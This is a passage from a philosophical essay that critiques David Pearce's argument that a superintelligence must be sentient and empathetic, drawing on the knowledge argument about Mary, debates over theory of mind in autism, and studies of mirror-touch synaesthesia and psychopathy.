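*Singularity Hypotheses* includes short replies to most of its chapters, and the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh wrote the reply to Pearce, "The Optimism of Discontinuity". He argues that Pearce's case depends on a sudden technological leap as much as the case made by people who predict machine superintelligence. In his view, people will want to know what they will become before they rewrite their own genes, and a computer could predict this only by simulating an entire human being in a realistic world. Nourbakhsh calls this imaginary computer the "Everything Engine" and says that steady gains in computing speed won't produce it.

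Nourbakhsh draws his best argument from robotics. In the 1980s, engineers tried to build robots in layers, perfecting simple behaviours before adding more complicated ones. The second layer caused errors in the first, and by the fourth, side effects had overwhelmed the project. He expects people who edit their genes to likewise spend their time repairing earlier edits, with mediocre results for generations.

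Pearce's own example supports his point. Researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene called NR2B, and the mice learned better but became more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person who made the same change could also add a variant of a second gene to dull the pain. He admits that the factors to consider "soon snowball", and he hasn't yet considered how the second edit might affect the first.

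Nourbakhsh also says, less convincingly, that permanent happiness for everyone would turn into drudgery. Drudgery is unpleasant, so a person who felt it would not be permanently happy, and Pearce had already proposed moods that vary above a high minimum. Nourbakhsh agrees that the computers of the day showed no trace of consciousness, but he offers no argument on the main issue, whether superintelligence requires feeling at all.

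### The dispute over "autistic"

Pearce's name for formal intelligence comes from the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, whose book *Mindblindness* (1995) explained autism as difficulty recognising that other people have beliefs and desires. Ten years earlier, Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith had shown children a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The experimenters asked where Sally would look for it when she came back. Most typical four-year-olds and most children with Down's syndrome correctly chose the basket, but 16 of the 20 autistic children chose the box.

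In his chapter, Pearce generalizes from a finding about some children to a kind of mind. He writes that autistic intelligence "cannot begin to understand its own mind", compares this with digital computers, and calls the paperclip maximizer "recognisably autistic". He also says that the people who design IQ tests score abnormally high on Baron-Cohen's questionnaire for autistic traits. The study he cites tested scientists and mathematicians, among others, but provides no specific evidence about the designers of IQ tests.

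Even the original experiment doesn't support such a sweeping description, since four of the autistic children passed. Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau reviewed the later research in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (2019). They found several of the classic results had failed to replicate, and other groups, such as children with language impairments, also do badly on these tests. Scores on the different tests correlate poorly with one another and don't reliably predict social behavior or empathy. Autistic people do score lower on average in many studies, so a modest version of the theory may survive, but not the claim that they are blind to minds, including their own.

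Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, made a different objection in 2012, the year Pearce's chapter appeared. He argued that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, both have failed, though psychologists usually attribute the failure to the autistic person. He called this the "double empathy problem". Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 by having people pass a story along a chain. Chains of autistic people preserved as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. In a larger study in 2025, they found no difference between the three kinds of chain. The results count against the theory that autistic people communicate poorly in general, but they leave it uncertain how much harder it is for autistic and non-autistic people to communicate with each other.

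Pearce can drop the autism label and still distinguish formal ability from understanding people. A theorem-proving program has only formal ability, whatever is true of autism. He seems to need the label less than he once did, since it appears only once in "Humans and Intelligent Machines", in quotation marks, and not at all in the 2024 slides. But he loses his human evidence, because he had presented autism as a natural example of powerful formal reasoning cut off from other minds, and used it to suggest that a machine of that kind would be easy to outwit. He now has to show from the machines themselves that they can't understand people.

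Milton's argument may also help Pearce. If people best understand those whose experience resembles their own, that fits Pearce's view that knowing a mind depends partly on sharing its experiences. Non-autistic people would then be poor judges of some minds, and Pearce makes a similar claim about all humans when he calls them "quasi-sociopaths" by posthuman standards.

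## Knowing what an experience is like

Pearce bases his claim that a superintelligence must know experiences at first hand on an argument about ignorance. He offers it in his 2012 chapter to a sceptic who thinks that exotic states of mind pose no well-defined problem for a machine to solve.

1. Experiences are real features of the physical world.
2. A mind that can never learn about a basic feature of the world is not superintelligent.
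3. A system without experiences can never learn what experiences are like.
4. So a system without experiences is not superintelligent.

Pearce reaches the first premise by provisionally assuming that every mental state is identical with some physical state. A headache then happens at a particular place and time, as a thunderstorm does, and a complete science would have to explain it. Few people will object, since even a philosopher who thinks minds are not physical can agree that headaches are part of the world, and the rest of the argument relies only on that.

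The words "can never" matter because every mind has gaps in its knowledge. A superintelligence might not know how many beetles live in Brazil, but it could find out. Pearce is describing a "constitutionally ignorant" mind, whose make-up prevents it from gathering information about experience or reasoning about it. In his 2024 slides, he describes the ignorance of classical computers as "architecturally hardwired".

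The argument applies only to systems that have no experience, and it doesn't establish which systems those are. Pearce includes digital computers because of his theory of binding, but in a 2026 post on his website, HedWeb, he advises readers to believe him about this only if experiments confirm the theory. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel allows that conscious AI may be impossible in the near term, "but not obviously so". So we will assume a machine that feels nothing and ask what it would be missing.

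### Heat engines and agony

Pearce bases the second premise on his comparison with the second law of thermodynamics. That law implies that no engine running in a cycle can convert all the heat it absorbs into useful work. An engineer who could never grasp this might keep designing engines that were meant to do so, and they would fail. In his later paper, Pearce adds basic arithmetic to the comparison. If a person could not learn arithmetic, shopkeepers could cheat him every day of his life.

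In both examples, the ignorance leads to failure. A machine that can never learn what agony is like may still know that people in agony scream, plead and give up secrets. If its ignorance never causes it to fail at anything, the comparison is weaker. Pearce could insist that a mind that misses so much of reality isn't superintelligent however well it performs, but that relies on his own definition of the word, which Bostrom doesn't share.

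### Bats, a blind tribe and a baffled machine

Pearce asks us to imagine creatures whose main sense is echolocation, but who also have opposable thumbs, a rich grammar and advanced science. To understand them, we might wear a sonar device that turned echoes into pictures or tones. This would give us more sights and sounds, but we still wouldn't know how an echo feels to them. Pearce thinks we would need nerve cells like theirs. A functionalist, who thinks that experience depends on the pattern of processing and not on the material, might say that silicon chips would work too. Pearce replies that we will find out whether they do only by experimenting on ourselves.

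The example shows that instruments can provide information without providing an experience. It also gives his critics some support, because his echolocating creatures and humans presumably both know the second law of thermodynamics despite their different senses. The creatures have mastered science without seeing a colour, and human engineers built sonar without knowing what it is like to be a bat.

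Pearce's story about the blind tribe and the vision-inducing drug shows how a mind could be ignorant without suspecting it. The longest version is in *The Dawn of Superspirituality* (2021), an essay for Immortalists Magazine. A few people take the drug, and their visions are so vivid that ordinary life seems like sleepwalking. Some see shapes and colours, while others see angels and demons. They can't agree on what they have found, and have no public standard for the words they use to describe it. When the drug wears off, they can't properly recapture the visions, and recordings of what they said sound incoherent even to them. The elders complain that the drug-takers, though some become philosophers, produce no testable hypotheses, inventions or masterpieces, and the tribe bans the drug.

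The elders haven't made a mistake in logic. People who are blind from birth don't live in darkness, and this tribe has no word for blindness, so nothing seems to them to be missing. In Qualia Computing's *Their Scientific Significance is Hard to Overstate* (2017), Pearce gives a variant in which the blind creatures are ultra-intelligent extraterrestrials who lack the concepts to recognize their ignorance of vision. Pearce suspects we are in the same position. We have words such as "blind" and "deaf" for what some people lack, and he thinks we would need millions more to label the states of consciousness that all of us lack.

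Readers side with the drug-takers because they know how much sight matters. But sight gives us both information about distant objects and the look of colours, and the drug provides only the look. Most reasons for valuing sight, such as being able to catch a ball or notice a lorry, don't apply to visions that reveal nothing about the surroundings. Pearce rightly says that blind people who use devices that translate images into sound remain ignorant of visual experience, but the devices might still help them find a door. When his imagined rationalists ask what knowledge the visions contain, Pearce answers only that he isn't equipped to understand the significance of radically altered states.

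Pearce also asks what an insentient machine would think consciousness researchers are doing. Some of them spend much of their lives taking unusual drugs and comparing the effects. The machine could record every dose, every change in the brain and every word of the reports. Pearce argues that it still couldn't understand what the research was about, or even know that it was a zombie, because no algorithm allows a system without experience to reason its way to the idea of experience.

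### What Mary learns

Philosophers used such outsiders long before Pearce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* traces the idea to examples such as C. D. Broad's "mathematical archangel" of 1925, who knows the exact structure of ammonia. The archangel could predict how the gas would affect the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it, but not what it would smell like.

The most famous example is Mary, whom the philosopher Frank Jackson introduced in 1982. She is a scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white monitor. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including how light from the sky leads somebody to say "The sky is blue". Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, writes that when she leaves the room and first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. In a 2022 survey by Gregory,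 Hendrickx and Turner, 82 per cent of respondents answered that Mary wouldn't know what seeing red is like while she was in the room.

Jackson concluded that physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, is false. He reasoned that if Mary knew all the physical facts and still had something to learn, some facts must not be physical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* records that he later retracted the argument. Pearce is a physicalist and needs only a weaker conclusion, that Mary is missing something important, which can be physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interpretation that suits him, on which Mary's case counts only against "objectivism", the view that a description any observer could understand, whatever its senses, could be complete.

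Mary already knows what it is to have an experience, because she sees black, white and grey and can feel pain, so she can wonder what a new experience would be like. Pearce's machine has no experiences. Its ignorance therefore looks deeper than hers, and some of the replies to Jackson are harder to apply to it.

### An ability instead of a fact

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains abilities when she leaves the room, not a new fact. On their view, she is like someone who has read everything about swimming and then learns to swim. Nemirow thought that knowing what an experience is like is the same as knowing how to imagine having it. Lewis added the abilities to remember and recognise the experience, and at one point the ability to predict your own behaviour by imagining yourself in a situation.

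If Lewis and Nemirow are right, Pearce's machine lacks a skill but need not be ignorant of any fact. The comparison with thermodynamics then fails, because the second law is a fact. Pearce can reply that intelligence is a matter of ability, so a missing ability is still a defect. But a superintelligence doesn't need to do everything the way humans do. A woman might work out how she would react to an insult by imagining it, while a machine might predict her reaction from records of ten thousand people who were similarly insulted. If both get the right answer, the machine hasn't lost anything by being unable to imagine the insult.

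The view that Mary gains only abilities faces good objections. Earl Conee imagined Martha, who is highly skilled at visualising shades of colour. When she learns that cherry red lies midway between burgundy and fire red, she gains the ability to imagine it, but she doesn't know what cherry red is like until she actually imagines it.

Martine Nida-Rümelin's example of Marianna is more troubling for Lewis. Marianna has also lived without colour. Somebody shows her abstract paintings, red chairs and blue tables, but no sky or bananas. She then looks at a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide and wonders which has the colour that other people see in a clear sky. She might wrongly guess red. Unlike an ability, her guess can be false, which suggests that she still has a fact to learn.

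Marianna's case also shows that understanding other people's experiences takes two kinds of knowledge. She knows what blue is like but doesn't know that other people see it when they look at the sky. Pearce's machine might have the opposite problem. It could correctly identify a person's experience from their brain state without knowing what any human experience was like.

### A new way of knowing an old fact

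Many physicalists think that Mary does gain factual knowledge, but of a fact she already knew in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of John, who is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John and believes he is in Venice. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he realises "I am in Amsterdam", he gains new knowledge of a fact he already knew. On this view, Mary already knew about the brain state that is the experience of red. Once she has been in that state, she can think about it with a new concept, which philosophers call a phenomenal concept.

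This reply helps Pearce in one way, because it fits his physicalism and implies that a machine without experiences can't form a concept that most people have. But it also implies that the machine could know every fact about agony, which would make "constitutionally ignorant" an exaggeration. His critics can't assume that the missing concept is harmless, though, since John will still miss his train despite knowing all the facts about where people are.

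How much Pearce's machine is missing depends on what the concept it lacks would reveal. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, David Chalmers distinguishes concepts that identify an experience by its relations, such as "the experience people typically have when they look at tomatoes", from a "pure phenomenal concept", which identifies the experience by what it is like in itself. The machine could have concepts of the first kind. Philip Goff argues that if a phenomenal concept reveals the nature of an experience, Mary's physical knowledge must have left that nature out. Pearce believes something similar, since he agrees with Lockwood that experience reveals what some matter is in itself. On this view, the machine's ignorance is enormous. It is missing much less if, as Brian Loar thought, a phenomenal concept is only an ability to recognise a certain brain state when you are in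 it.

Derek Ball and Michael Tye argue that people can have the concept of an experience without having had the experience. A patient can have the concept of arthritis by using the word as doctors do, even if he knows almost nothing about the disease. They argue that Mary has her colour concepts in this way before she leaves the room. By the same reasoning, a machine trained on human writing might have the concept of pain, and could correctly answer Pearce's question about what consciousness researchers are doing. Torin Alter replies that Mary has only borrowed her colour concepts and masters them when she sees colours. If he is right, the machine could give the correct answer without fully understanding it.

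### Nothing new to learn

Daniel Dennett denies that Mary would learn anything. He thinks that if somebody tried to trick her on her first day out by handing her a blue banana, she would notice at once that it was the wrong colour, because she knows everything about how blue and yellow things affect people.

If Dennett is right, physical knowledge might be enough to reveal what experiences are like, which would undermine the third premise of Pearce's argument. One response is that Mary still has to see the banana before she can think "so this is blue", so her earlier knowledge was incomplete. Dennett's point is also hard to extend to the machine. Mary has a working visual system, which she could perhaps use to imagine blue if her knowledge were complete, but a system with no capacity for visual experience could not do this. Dennett could answer that once the machine knows everything that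 pain does, it knows all there is to know about pain. Pearce finds that incredible, and so do many people who reject the rest of his theory.

Daniel Stoljar objects more cautiously that we don't know all the physical facts about colour vision, so we can't easily judge what somebody who did know them could work out. This should worry Pearce, because a superintelligence might know far more about the brain than we do.

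Even so, the third premise is plausible for a machine that has never felt anything. Lewis would say the machine lacks an ability, and Loar would say it lacks a concept, but both would agree that it lacks something that anyone who has had a toothache has.

### Does the ignorance cost anything?

In 1958, the philosopher Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian with no sense of compassion or piety watching human beings commemorate an armistice. He supposed that the Martian could predict everything they would do, including every word they would say, without knowing what the occasion was like for them. If a machine could be like Feigl's Martian, not knowing what human experiences are like wouldn't stop it from reaching any goal that depended only on how people behave.

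Knut Nordby, a psychologist who specialised in colour vision, saw no colours at all. He could study the subject because he had access to wavelengths, retinas and other people's answers. He had plenty of other experiences, so his career doesn't prove that a machine with no experiences could do the same.

Pearce argues that a machine could not be like the Martian, starting from the claim that experience has effects. He rejects epiphenomenalism, the view that the brain produces experiences but that experiences have no effects, as a theory "whose truth would forbid its own articulation". People talk and write about their experiences, he points out, and talking and writing are physical events. If experiences had no effects, they couldn't be among the causes of what people say about them.

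That conclusion is a little too strong. Jackson accepted epiphenomenalism in the 1982 paper that introduced Mary, and an epiphenomenalist can say that one brain process causes both the pain and the words "I am in pain", so people could still state the theory even if pain had no effects. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if people described their pains accurately and the pains played no part in causing the descriptions. Pearce is probably right that experience has effects, though he admits that he can't explain how, and his 2024 slides list the question as unsolved.

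He also appeals to evolution. In *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*, he compares waking life with dreamless sleep. A sleeper's brain still processes information in extremely complex ways, but a person who never woke up would risk starving or getting eaten. However, sleep also blocks most sensory input and keeps the body still, so the comparison doesn't show what experience itself contributes. And even if experience keeps animals alive, a machine might do the same job without it, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

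So even if feelings have the effects Pearce describes, this doesn't show that a superintelligence must share them. An observer can often predict the effects of something that it can't feel. Human beings apparently don't sense the Earth's magnetic field, as some birds do, yet sailors have crossed oceans with a compass. This reply is particularly hard for Pearce to avoid because he is a physicalist who holds that the equations of physics capture the behaviour of everything in the world, including the brains of people who talk about consciousness. Anyone who could solve those equations would predict what people say about consciousness without needing to know what it was like to be them.

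Pearce raises this objection himself and gives two answers. He says that nobody has any idea how to program the digital counterpart of a unified self that could investigate its own experience. He also says that a mathematical description can exist without a real machine having practical access to it. He compares the description with the digits of pi. If every finite string of digits occurs somewhere in pi, then pi contains a complete record of your mind, but this won't make you immortal. In the 2012 chapter, he adds that calculating a person's behaviour from the atoms up would take longer than the age of the universe.

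Pearce is surely right about the atoms. But meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule of air, and Pearce grants that a machine could predict from habit that Fred will walk to the bus stop again today, or use statistics to make fallible forecasts of the stock market. Most manipulation and negotiation requires predictions that are harder than these but easier than calculating every atom in Fred's brain. Experiments are needed to find out whether an unfeeling machine can make them, since the fact that feelings have effects doesn't settle the question.

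Large language models can write fluently about pain, colour and the mystery of consciousness, and Pearce says that they feel nothing. He can explain their fluency by saying that they learned from humans, whose experiences are the original source of such talk. But if he is right, an unfeeling system can learn to reproduce some of the effects of experience, including the talk that is his main evidence that experience has effects at all.

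One of Pearce's own analogies also suggests that a mind could achieve its goals without knowing what an experience is like. You can replay one of Garry Kasparov's chess games from the written moves without knowing whether the pieces were wood or plastic, or whether he played online. Pearce uses this to show that copying a person's behaviour would tell you nothing about the texture of her experience. He adds that in our case the textures are the only reason the game matters. That may be true, but a player can win without knowing what the pieces feel like.

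The ignorance is more likely to cause problems when the goal concerns experience. A hospital might ask the machine to make sure that no patient suffers during surgery. A patient who has received a muscle relaxant but, by mistake, no anaesthetic may lie still while in agony. The machine could learn to detect this from brain recordings if other patients had reported when they felt pain during such recordings. But if it were asked to design a pleasant state of consciousness that no creature has ever had, it would have no reports to learn from and couldn't try the state for itself. It would have to find volunteers to try it and ask them what it was like.

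Pearce has therefore found problems that an unfeeling machine couldn't solve without help from beings that feel, unless its science were good enough to predict their answers. This gives some support to the second premise even on Legg and Hutter's definition, since an agent that needs help in some environments is less capable than one that doesn't. But most of what a powerful machine might try to do, such as making paperclips, doesn't involve these problems.

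### Do humans fail too?

No human knows what echolocation is like for a bat, so Pearce's test seems to exclude us too. He agrees that we are ignorant, and says that some states of consciousness are as closed to human minds as Picasso is to an earthworm. Our exclusion isn't a problem for his claim in itself, since nobody thinks humans are superintelligent. But Pearce also writes that an agent with this kind of ignorance can't be "intelligent, let alone superintelligent", so if ignorance of a bat's experience is enough to fail, nobody has ever been intelligent.

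He can avoid this result by distinguishing between missing some kinds of experience and missing all of them. A person who has never tasted a mango still knows what tasting is and can understand roughly what she has missed, whereas the machine has no first-hand knowledge of any experience. This difference explains why we might call a blind physicist brilliant but hesitate to say the same of the machine.

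However, the distinction makes the test very easy to pass. A creature whose only experience was a faint itch would know one experience at first hand but have no idea what agony is. Pearce needs a reason to demand more than the itch, and his best one is that pleasure and pain matter more than other experiences. That supports requiring knowledge of suffering and joy, but it doesn't obviously require a superintelligence to explore echolocation, or the millions of other states he thinks remain to be explored, except where they are pleasant or painful.

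The machine's ignorance may also be no more permanent than ours. If people could one day give themselves the nerve cells of a bat, as Pearce thinks they might, a capable enough machine could presumably grow living brain tissue and connect itself to it. This is consistent with the premise that an unfeeling system can't know what experiences are like, because the combined system would have experiences. The people in Pearce's example would change themselves out of curiosity about bats, whereas a paperclip maximizer would grow the tissue only if it expected to get more paperclips.

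## Perspective-taking and empathy

A machine that had felt pain might still not know when someone else was in pain. Pearce tries to address this problem with his second claim, that a mind that fully understood someone else's pain would feel something matching it. He bases this claim on the human ability to "read" minds, but he uses that phrase, along with "perspective-taking" and "empathy", to mean at least four different things.

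Suppose a woman comes home after failing an interview for a job she badly wanted. Her husband may predict that she will go to bed without eating, know that she feels humiliated, feel a pang of humiliation himself, and want to make things better for her. These four responses can occur separately, though they are easy to mistake for one ability because they happen together in a good marriage. A flatmate who had seen her fail before could predict from her past behaviour alone that she would skip dinner. A rival could know exactly how humiliated she is and enjoy it. Her small son might burst into tears with her but be no help. A neighbour might feel nothing in particular and still bring her a casserole.

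Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling something that matches it. Pearce's claim depends on linking both to prediction and to the desire to help. In his account, predicting people well in open-ended situations requires knowing how they feel, knowing it fully requires feeling it, and anyone who feels it will want to help.

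### Mind-reading without bias

Pearce credits the success of our species to grammar and mind-reading. Conversation relies on both, because a listener has to work out what the words mean and what the speaker intends.

In his slides on empathetic superintelligence, Pearce considers the objection that "empathetic intelligence" is only a flattering name for agreeableness, a personality trait. He answers that mind-reading is difficult mental work, which evolution shaped to serve our genes. He lists tribal hunting, genocide, factory farming, the Manhattan Project and Microsoft among the things it has made easier. He is right that predicting people and knowing what they feel are skills. But agreeableness has more to do with sharing people's feelings and wanting to help them, and his list shows how much people can do with the skills alone.

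A full-spectrum superintelligence would have what Pearce calls a "bias-free generalisation" of these skills. It would understand your thoughts and feelings better than you do, and extend the same understanding to every subject of experience. He regards our failure to do this as ignorance of "an objective feature of the natural world", and only partly as a moral failing. He is partly right. If your headache is as real as mine, I make a mistake when I treat it as less real. But I could correct the mistake without feeling your headache, just as astronomers correct for their position on Earth without leaving it.

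Pearce himself describes a case in which better knowledge of other minds makes people less friendly. He expects brain scanners to make a kind of telepathy possible soon. He quotes Longfellow's hope that if we could read the secret history of our enemies, their sorrows would disarm us, but points out that many of the thoughts we would share are ill-natured. He predicts that most people would find mutual mind-reading traumatic, and that most relationships would collapse, unless everyone was permanently on something like MDMA. He explains this by saying that evolution filled human minds with unpleasant things. That may be so, but the telepaths' friendliness would then come from the drug, since they would have the same access to each other's minds without it.

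### A touch on someone else's cheek

Pearce's best example of a mind that feels what others feel, as well as knowing about it, is the mirror-touch synaesthete, who feels a touch on her own body when she sees someone else being touched. Pearce writes that if she sees you cut yourself, she is liable to feel a stab of pain as sharp as yours. He thinks the condition makes deliberate unfriendliness "in effect, biologically impossible", and he calls it a "tantalising hint" of what a full-spectrum superintelligence could do. In the slides, he suggests that future parents might choose the condition for their children.

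Mirror-touch synaesthesia is real, although researchers can't observe it directly. Banissy and Ward (2007), in *Mirror-touch synesthesia is linked with empathy*, tested for it by tapping people on one cheek, both cheeks or neither, and asking them where they felt the tap. During the test, the participants watched another person being touched and tried to ignore it. This is hard for a synaesthete, who may answer "both" if she is tapped on the left cheek while the sight of the other person being touched produces a feeling on her right. The ten synaesthetes made more of these errors than the controls, and they were slower when the real and the synaesthetic touch were in different places.

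Estimates of how common mirror-touch is depend heavily on how researchers ask about it. In *Mirror-touch and ticker tape experiences in synesthesia*, Chun and Hupé (2013) describe a screening of 567 British undergraduates, 61 of whom reported mirror-touch. After interviews about what they felt while watching videos, only 14 remained, and only nine of those showed stronger interference than controls on a test like Banissy and Ward's. Those nine are the source of the usual estimate of 1.6 per cent. Chun and Hupé relied on a questionnaire and got a much higher figure. They handed out 3,743 flyers in Toulouse, and 383 people reported the experience online, which is 10 per cent of those who received a flyer, or 38 per cent of those who gave usable answers.

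Mirrored pain seems to be more common than mirrored touch. *Why vicarious experience is not an instance of synesthesia* cites a study in which about 30 per cent of people reported mirrored pain. If feeling any mirrored pain made cruelty impossible, nearly a third of people would be incapable of cruelty. Pearce could reply that most of these people feel only a twinge, while he means pain as acute as the victim's. But the sensations that researchers have measured in mirror-touch synaesthetes are usually mild too, as the next large study found.

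### Are mirror-touch synaesthetes more empathetic?

Pearce calls mirror-touch synaesthetes "hyper-empathetic" and cites Banissy and Ward's paper. They measured empathy with a questionnaire, the Empathy Quotient, which has separate scales for cognitive empathy, emotional reactivity and social skills. The ten synaesthetes averaged 17.2 on emotional reactivity, compared with 13.6 for 45 people without mirror-touch. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 28 if the groups were really the same. The synaesthetes also averaged higher on cognitive empathy (19.3 against 15.5) and slightly higher on social skills, but neither difference was statistically significant. Banissy and Ward concluded that mirroring touch may affect some aspects of empathy and not others, though it is hard to tell which from only ten synaesthetes.

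Simon Baron-Cohen, whose work on autism gave Pearce his label for formal intelligence, tested the claim on a larger group. *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy* (Baron-Cohen, Robson and colleagues, 2016) compared 46 mirror-touch synaesthetes with 46 people without synaesthesia and 36 who saw letters or numbers in colour. The 40 mirror-touch synaesthetes who completed the Empathy Quotient averaged 12.6 on emotional reactivity, slightly below the 14.0 of people without synaesthesia. The groups didn't differ reliably on cognitive empathy either, or in identifying emotions from photographs of faces or of the eyes alone. The mirror-touch group did significantly worse on social skills. Of all 135 people who reported mirror-touch and had no excluding condition, 30 per cent also reported an autism diagnosis, but the researchers had recruited partly from a database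 of autistic volunteers.

The weak point of this study is that participants identified themselves as synaesthetes by answering a question. Fewer than a third of the 135 returned a further test in which they watched videos and rated what they felt. Those who returned it rated touches to people at an average of 1.5 on a scale that went up to 5. Some may well have had only a slight form of the condition, or have misunderstood the question, as many of the British undergraduates apparently did.

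In *The relationship between Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia and Empathy*, Ward, Schnakenberg and Banissy used a stricter measure than Banissy and Ward had used before. They showed people 14 short videos of a person being touched and counted how many produced a feeling of touch in the viewer. Only about 2 per cent of 283 undergraduates felt it in seven or more. The researchers then gave further tests to 103 people with scores from across the range. Those who felt touch in more of the videos tended to score higher on emotional reactivity and were better at judging subtle expressions of happiness and anger. They didn't score higher on cognitive empathy or on the perspective-taking scale of a second questionnaire.

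The correlation with emotional reactivity was 0.26, which means that mirror-touch accounts for about 7 per cent of the differences between people on that scale. Ward and colleagues found a clear gap between synaesthetes and others only with a cut-off of nine videos or more, which they chose after trying several. They think that Baron-Cohen's team set the cut-off too low to detect the effect. They may be right, but if only the most extreme synaesthetes are more empathetic, and then only in some respects, the condition is a weak model for a godlike understanding of other minds. On balance, Ward and colleagues, two of whom had written the paper that Pearce cites, reject the idea that the condition is "a kind of hyper-empathy" and prefer to call it a different style of empathy.

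### Whose sensation is it?

Pearce's argument is stronger under one of the two main explanations of mirror-touch than under the other. When most people watch someone being touched, some of the brain areas that process their own sense of touch become active, but they don't feel anything. The threshold theory holds that this activity is unusually strong in mirror-touch synaesthetes, so they consciously feel a touch. The self-other theory holds that synaesthetes have trouble distinguishing their own bodies from other people's. The review *Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch* treats the theories as compatible and reports evidence for each, including an experiment in which stimulating the touch areas from outside the skull produced similar experiences in people without mirror-touch.

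Ward and colleagues found that mirror-touch synaesthetes differ from other people in what they feel, not just in how much. When people without mirror-touch watched somebody scratching and felt anything at all, they mostly felt itchy or tingly. Strong synaesthetes more often felt that someone was scratching them. The itchy onlookers had arguably come closer to the other person's experience, since people usually scratch because they itch. If the threshold theory fully explained mirror-touch, Pearce could say that synaesthetes have more of something we all have, and that a superintelligence would have more still.

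Other details raise the same doubt. Most synaesthetes feel the touch on the wrong side, as if they were looking in a mirror, so a touch on your left cheek produces a feeling on their right. Many also feel something when they see a hand touch a dummy, which feels nothing. When strong synaesthetes watch a hand touching an electric fan, they tend to feel it in their own fingers, so they seem to be simulating the person doing the touching. The sight of a touch sets off these sensations in the observer, and they may or may not resemble what the other person feels. A synaesthete watching an operation might feel the scalpel even though the anaesthetised patient felt nothing, and her synaesthesia wouldn't help her notice that a man sitting quietly on a bus was depressed.

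The self-other theory is more awkward for Pearce. Banissy and Ward (2013), in *Mechanisms of self-other representations and vicarious experiences of touch in mirror-touch synesthesia*, discuss an illusion in which a person watches a stranger's face being touched while her own is touched in time with it, and begins to find the stranger's face more like her own. Seeing the touch was enough to change how mirror-touch synaesthetes represented themselves. A person in that state has in a sense become worse at perspective-taking, because taking another person's perspective requires knowing that it is theirs. For example, someone who couldn't tell another person's fear from her own might run from a dog that was chasing only the other person.

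Pearce wants a mind that feels your pain "as its own" and also represents it accurately as a fact about you. Nothing rules out such a mind, and he says a superintelligence would lack the cognitive limitations of ordinary synaesthetes. But it would need an ability that mirror-touch synaesthesia doesn't supply and perhaps disrupts.

### Paying to spare someone pain

Even an inaccurate feeling might make people kinder. The idea that we help others because we feel something of their pain goes back at least to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1759 that we imagine ourselves in the body of a man on the rack. Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with money in *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes*. A participant lay in a brain scanner and watched a woman receive an electric shock or a blow on the hand from a belt. The participant then got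 six credits and could give up any number of them, each of which made the woman's next shock or blow one point milder on a ten-point scale. The woman was an actor and the films were recordings, but participants reported finding the set-up believable.

Thirteen of the participants said they felt other people's pain on their own bodies in everyday life, and 18 said they didn't. As the pain in the videos increased, those who shared it raised their donations more steeply than those who didn't. Ioumpa and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which magnetic pulses that interfered with the brain's touch areas disrupted the link between how much pain people saw and how much they gave. This is the best evidence in the synaesthesia research for Pearce's claim that sharing feelings leads to helping, because it suggests that the sensation contributes to the decision to give.

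The study by Ioumpa and colleagues doesn't show that mirrored pain is necessary for helping. The researchers excluded anyone whose donations barely followed the level of pain, which ruled out only one person without mirrored pain. The other 18 gave more when the woman was suffering more, although they reported no mirrored pain in daily life. The stakes were also small, since each credit was worth ten cents. The researchers asked about mirrored pain after the task, when a participant who had just spent an hour paying to protect a stranger might have been readier to report it.

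Nobody has tested whether mirror-touch makes cruelty impossible, and there are reasons to doubt it. In 2007, Live Science's *Study* quoted two synaesthetes who described different effects. Jane thought her synaesthesia made her more considerate. Alice said she couldn't understand how people enjoy violent films, since she has to look away and still feels it. Pearce uses Alice's remark in his slides as evidence of empathy. It may well be, but she responds by avoiding the sight of suffering, which doesn't end it, and her synaesthesia wouldn't stop her from signing an order to bomb a city she would never see.

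Pearce considers whether mirror-touch synaesthetes could be "evil". He says that you can't go around wantonly hurting people if you feel their pain as your own, but he admits that what he calls primitive synaesthetes may fail to act for the good of all because they can't work out what that requires. The word "wantonly" limits the first claim. A boxer accepts a great deal of pain for a title, so he might also accept a share of someone else's if the prize were large enough. Mirror-touch might stop people from hurting others for fun, but much of the harm that Pearce cares about, such as factory farming, is done for money and at a distance from the people who profit.

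### Empathy on request

Psychopathy provides a test from the other direction, because psychopaths can be skilled at reading people whom they then exploit. *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, a 2013 imaging study by Harma Meffert, Valeria Gazzola and colleagues, examined whether such people share others' feelings at all. The researchers scanned 18 offenders diagnosed with psychopathy and 26 men without the diagnosis. The men watched short films of one hand caressing, hitting or pushing away another. The researchers also did similar things to each man's own hand to find which brain regions became active when it happened to him.

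When they just watched the films, the psychopathic offenders showed less activity in those regions than the other men did. When the researchers told everyone to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling, most of the difference disappeared. So these men seemed able to share another person's experience, but didn't do it unless they had a reason to.

A later experiment found something similar for perspective-taking. Lindsay Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers (2018) showed male prisoners a cartoon figure in a room with dots on the walls and asked how many dots they themselves could see. Most people answer more slowly when the figure can see a different number of dots, because they register its view even though the task doesn't require it. This slowed the more psychopathic prisoners less, but they could still report what the figure saw when asked.

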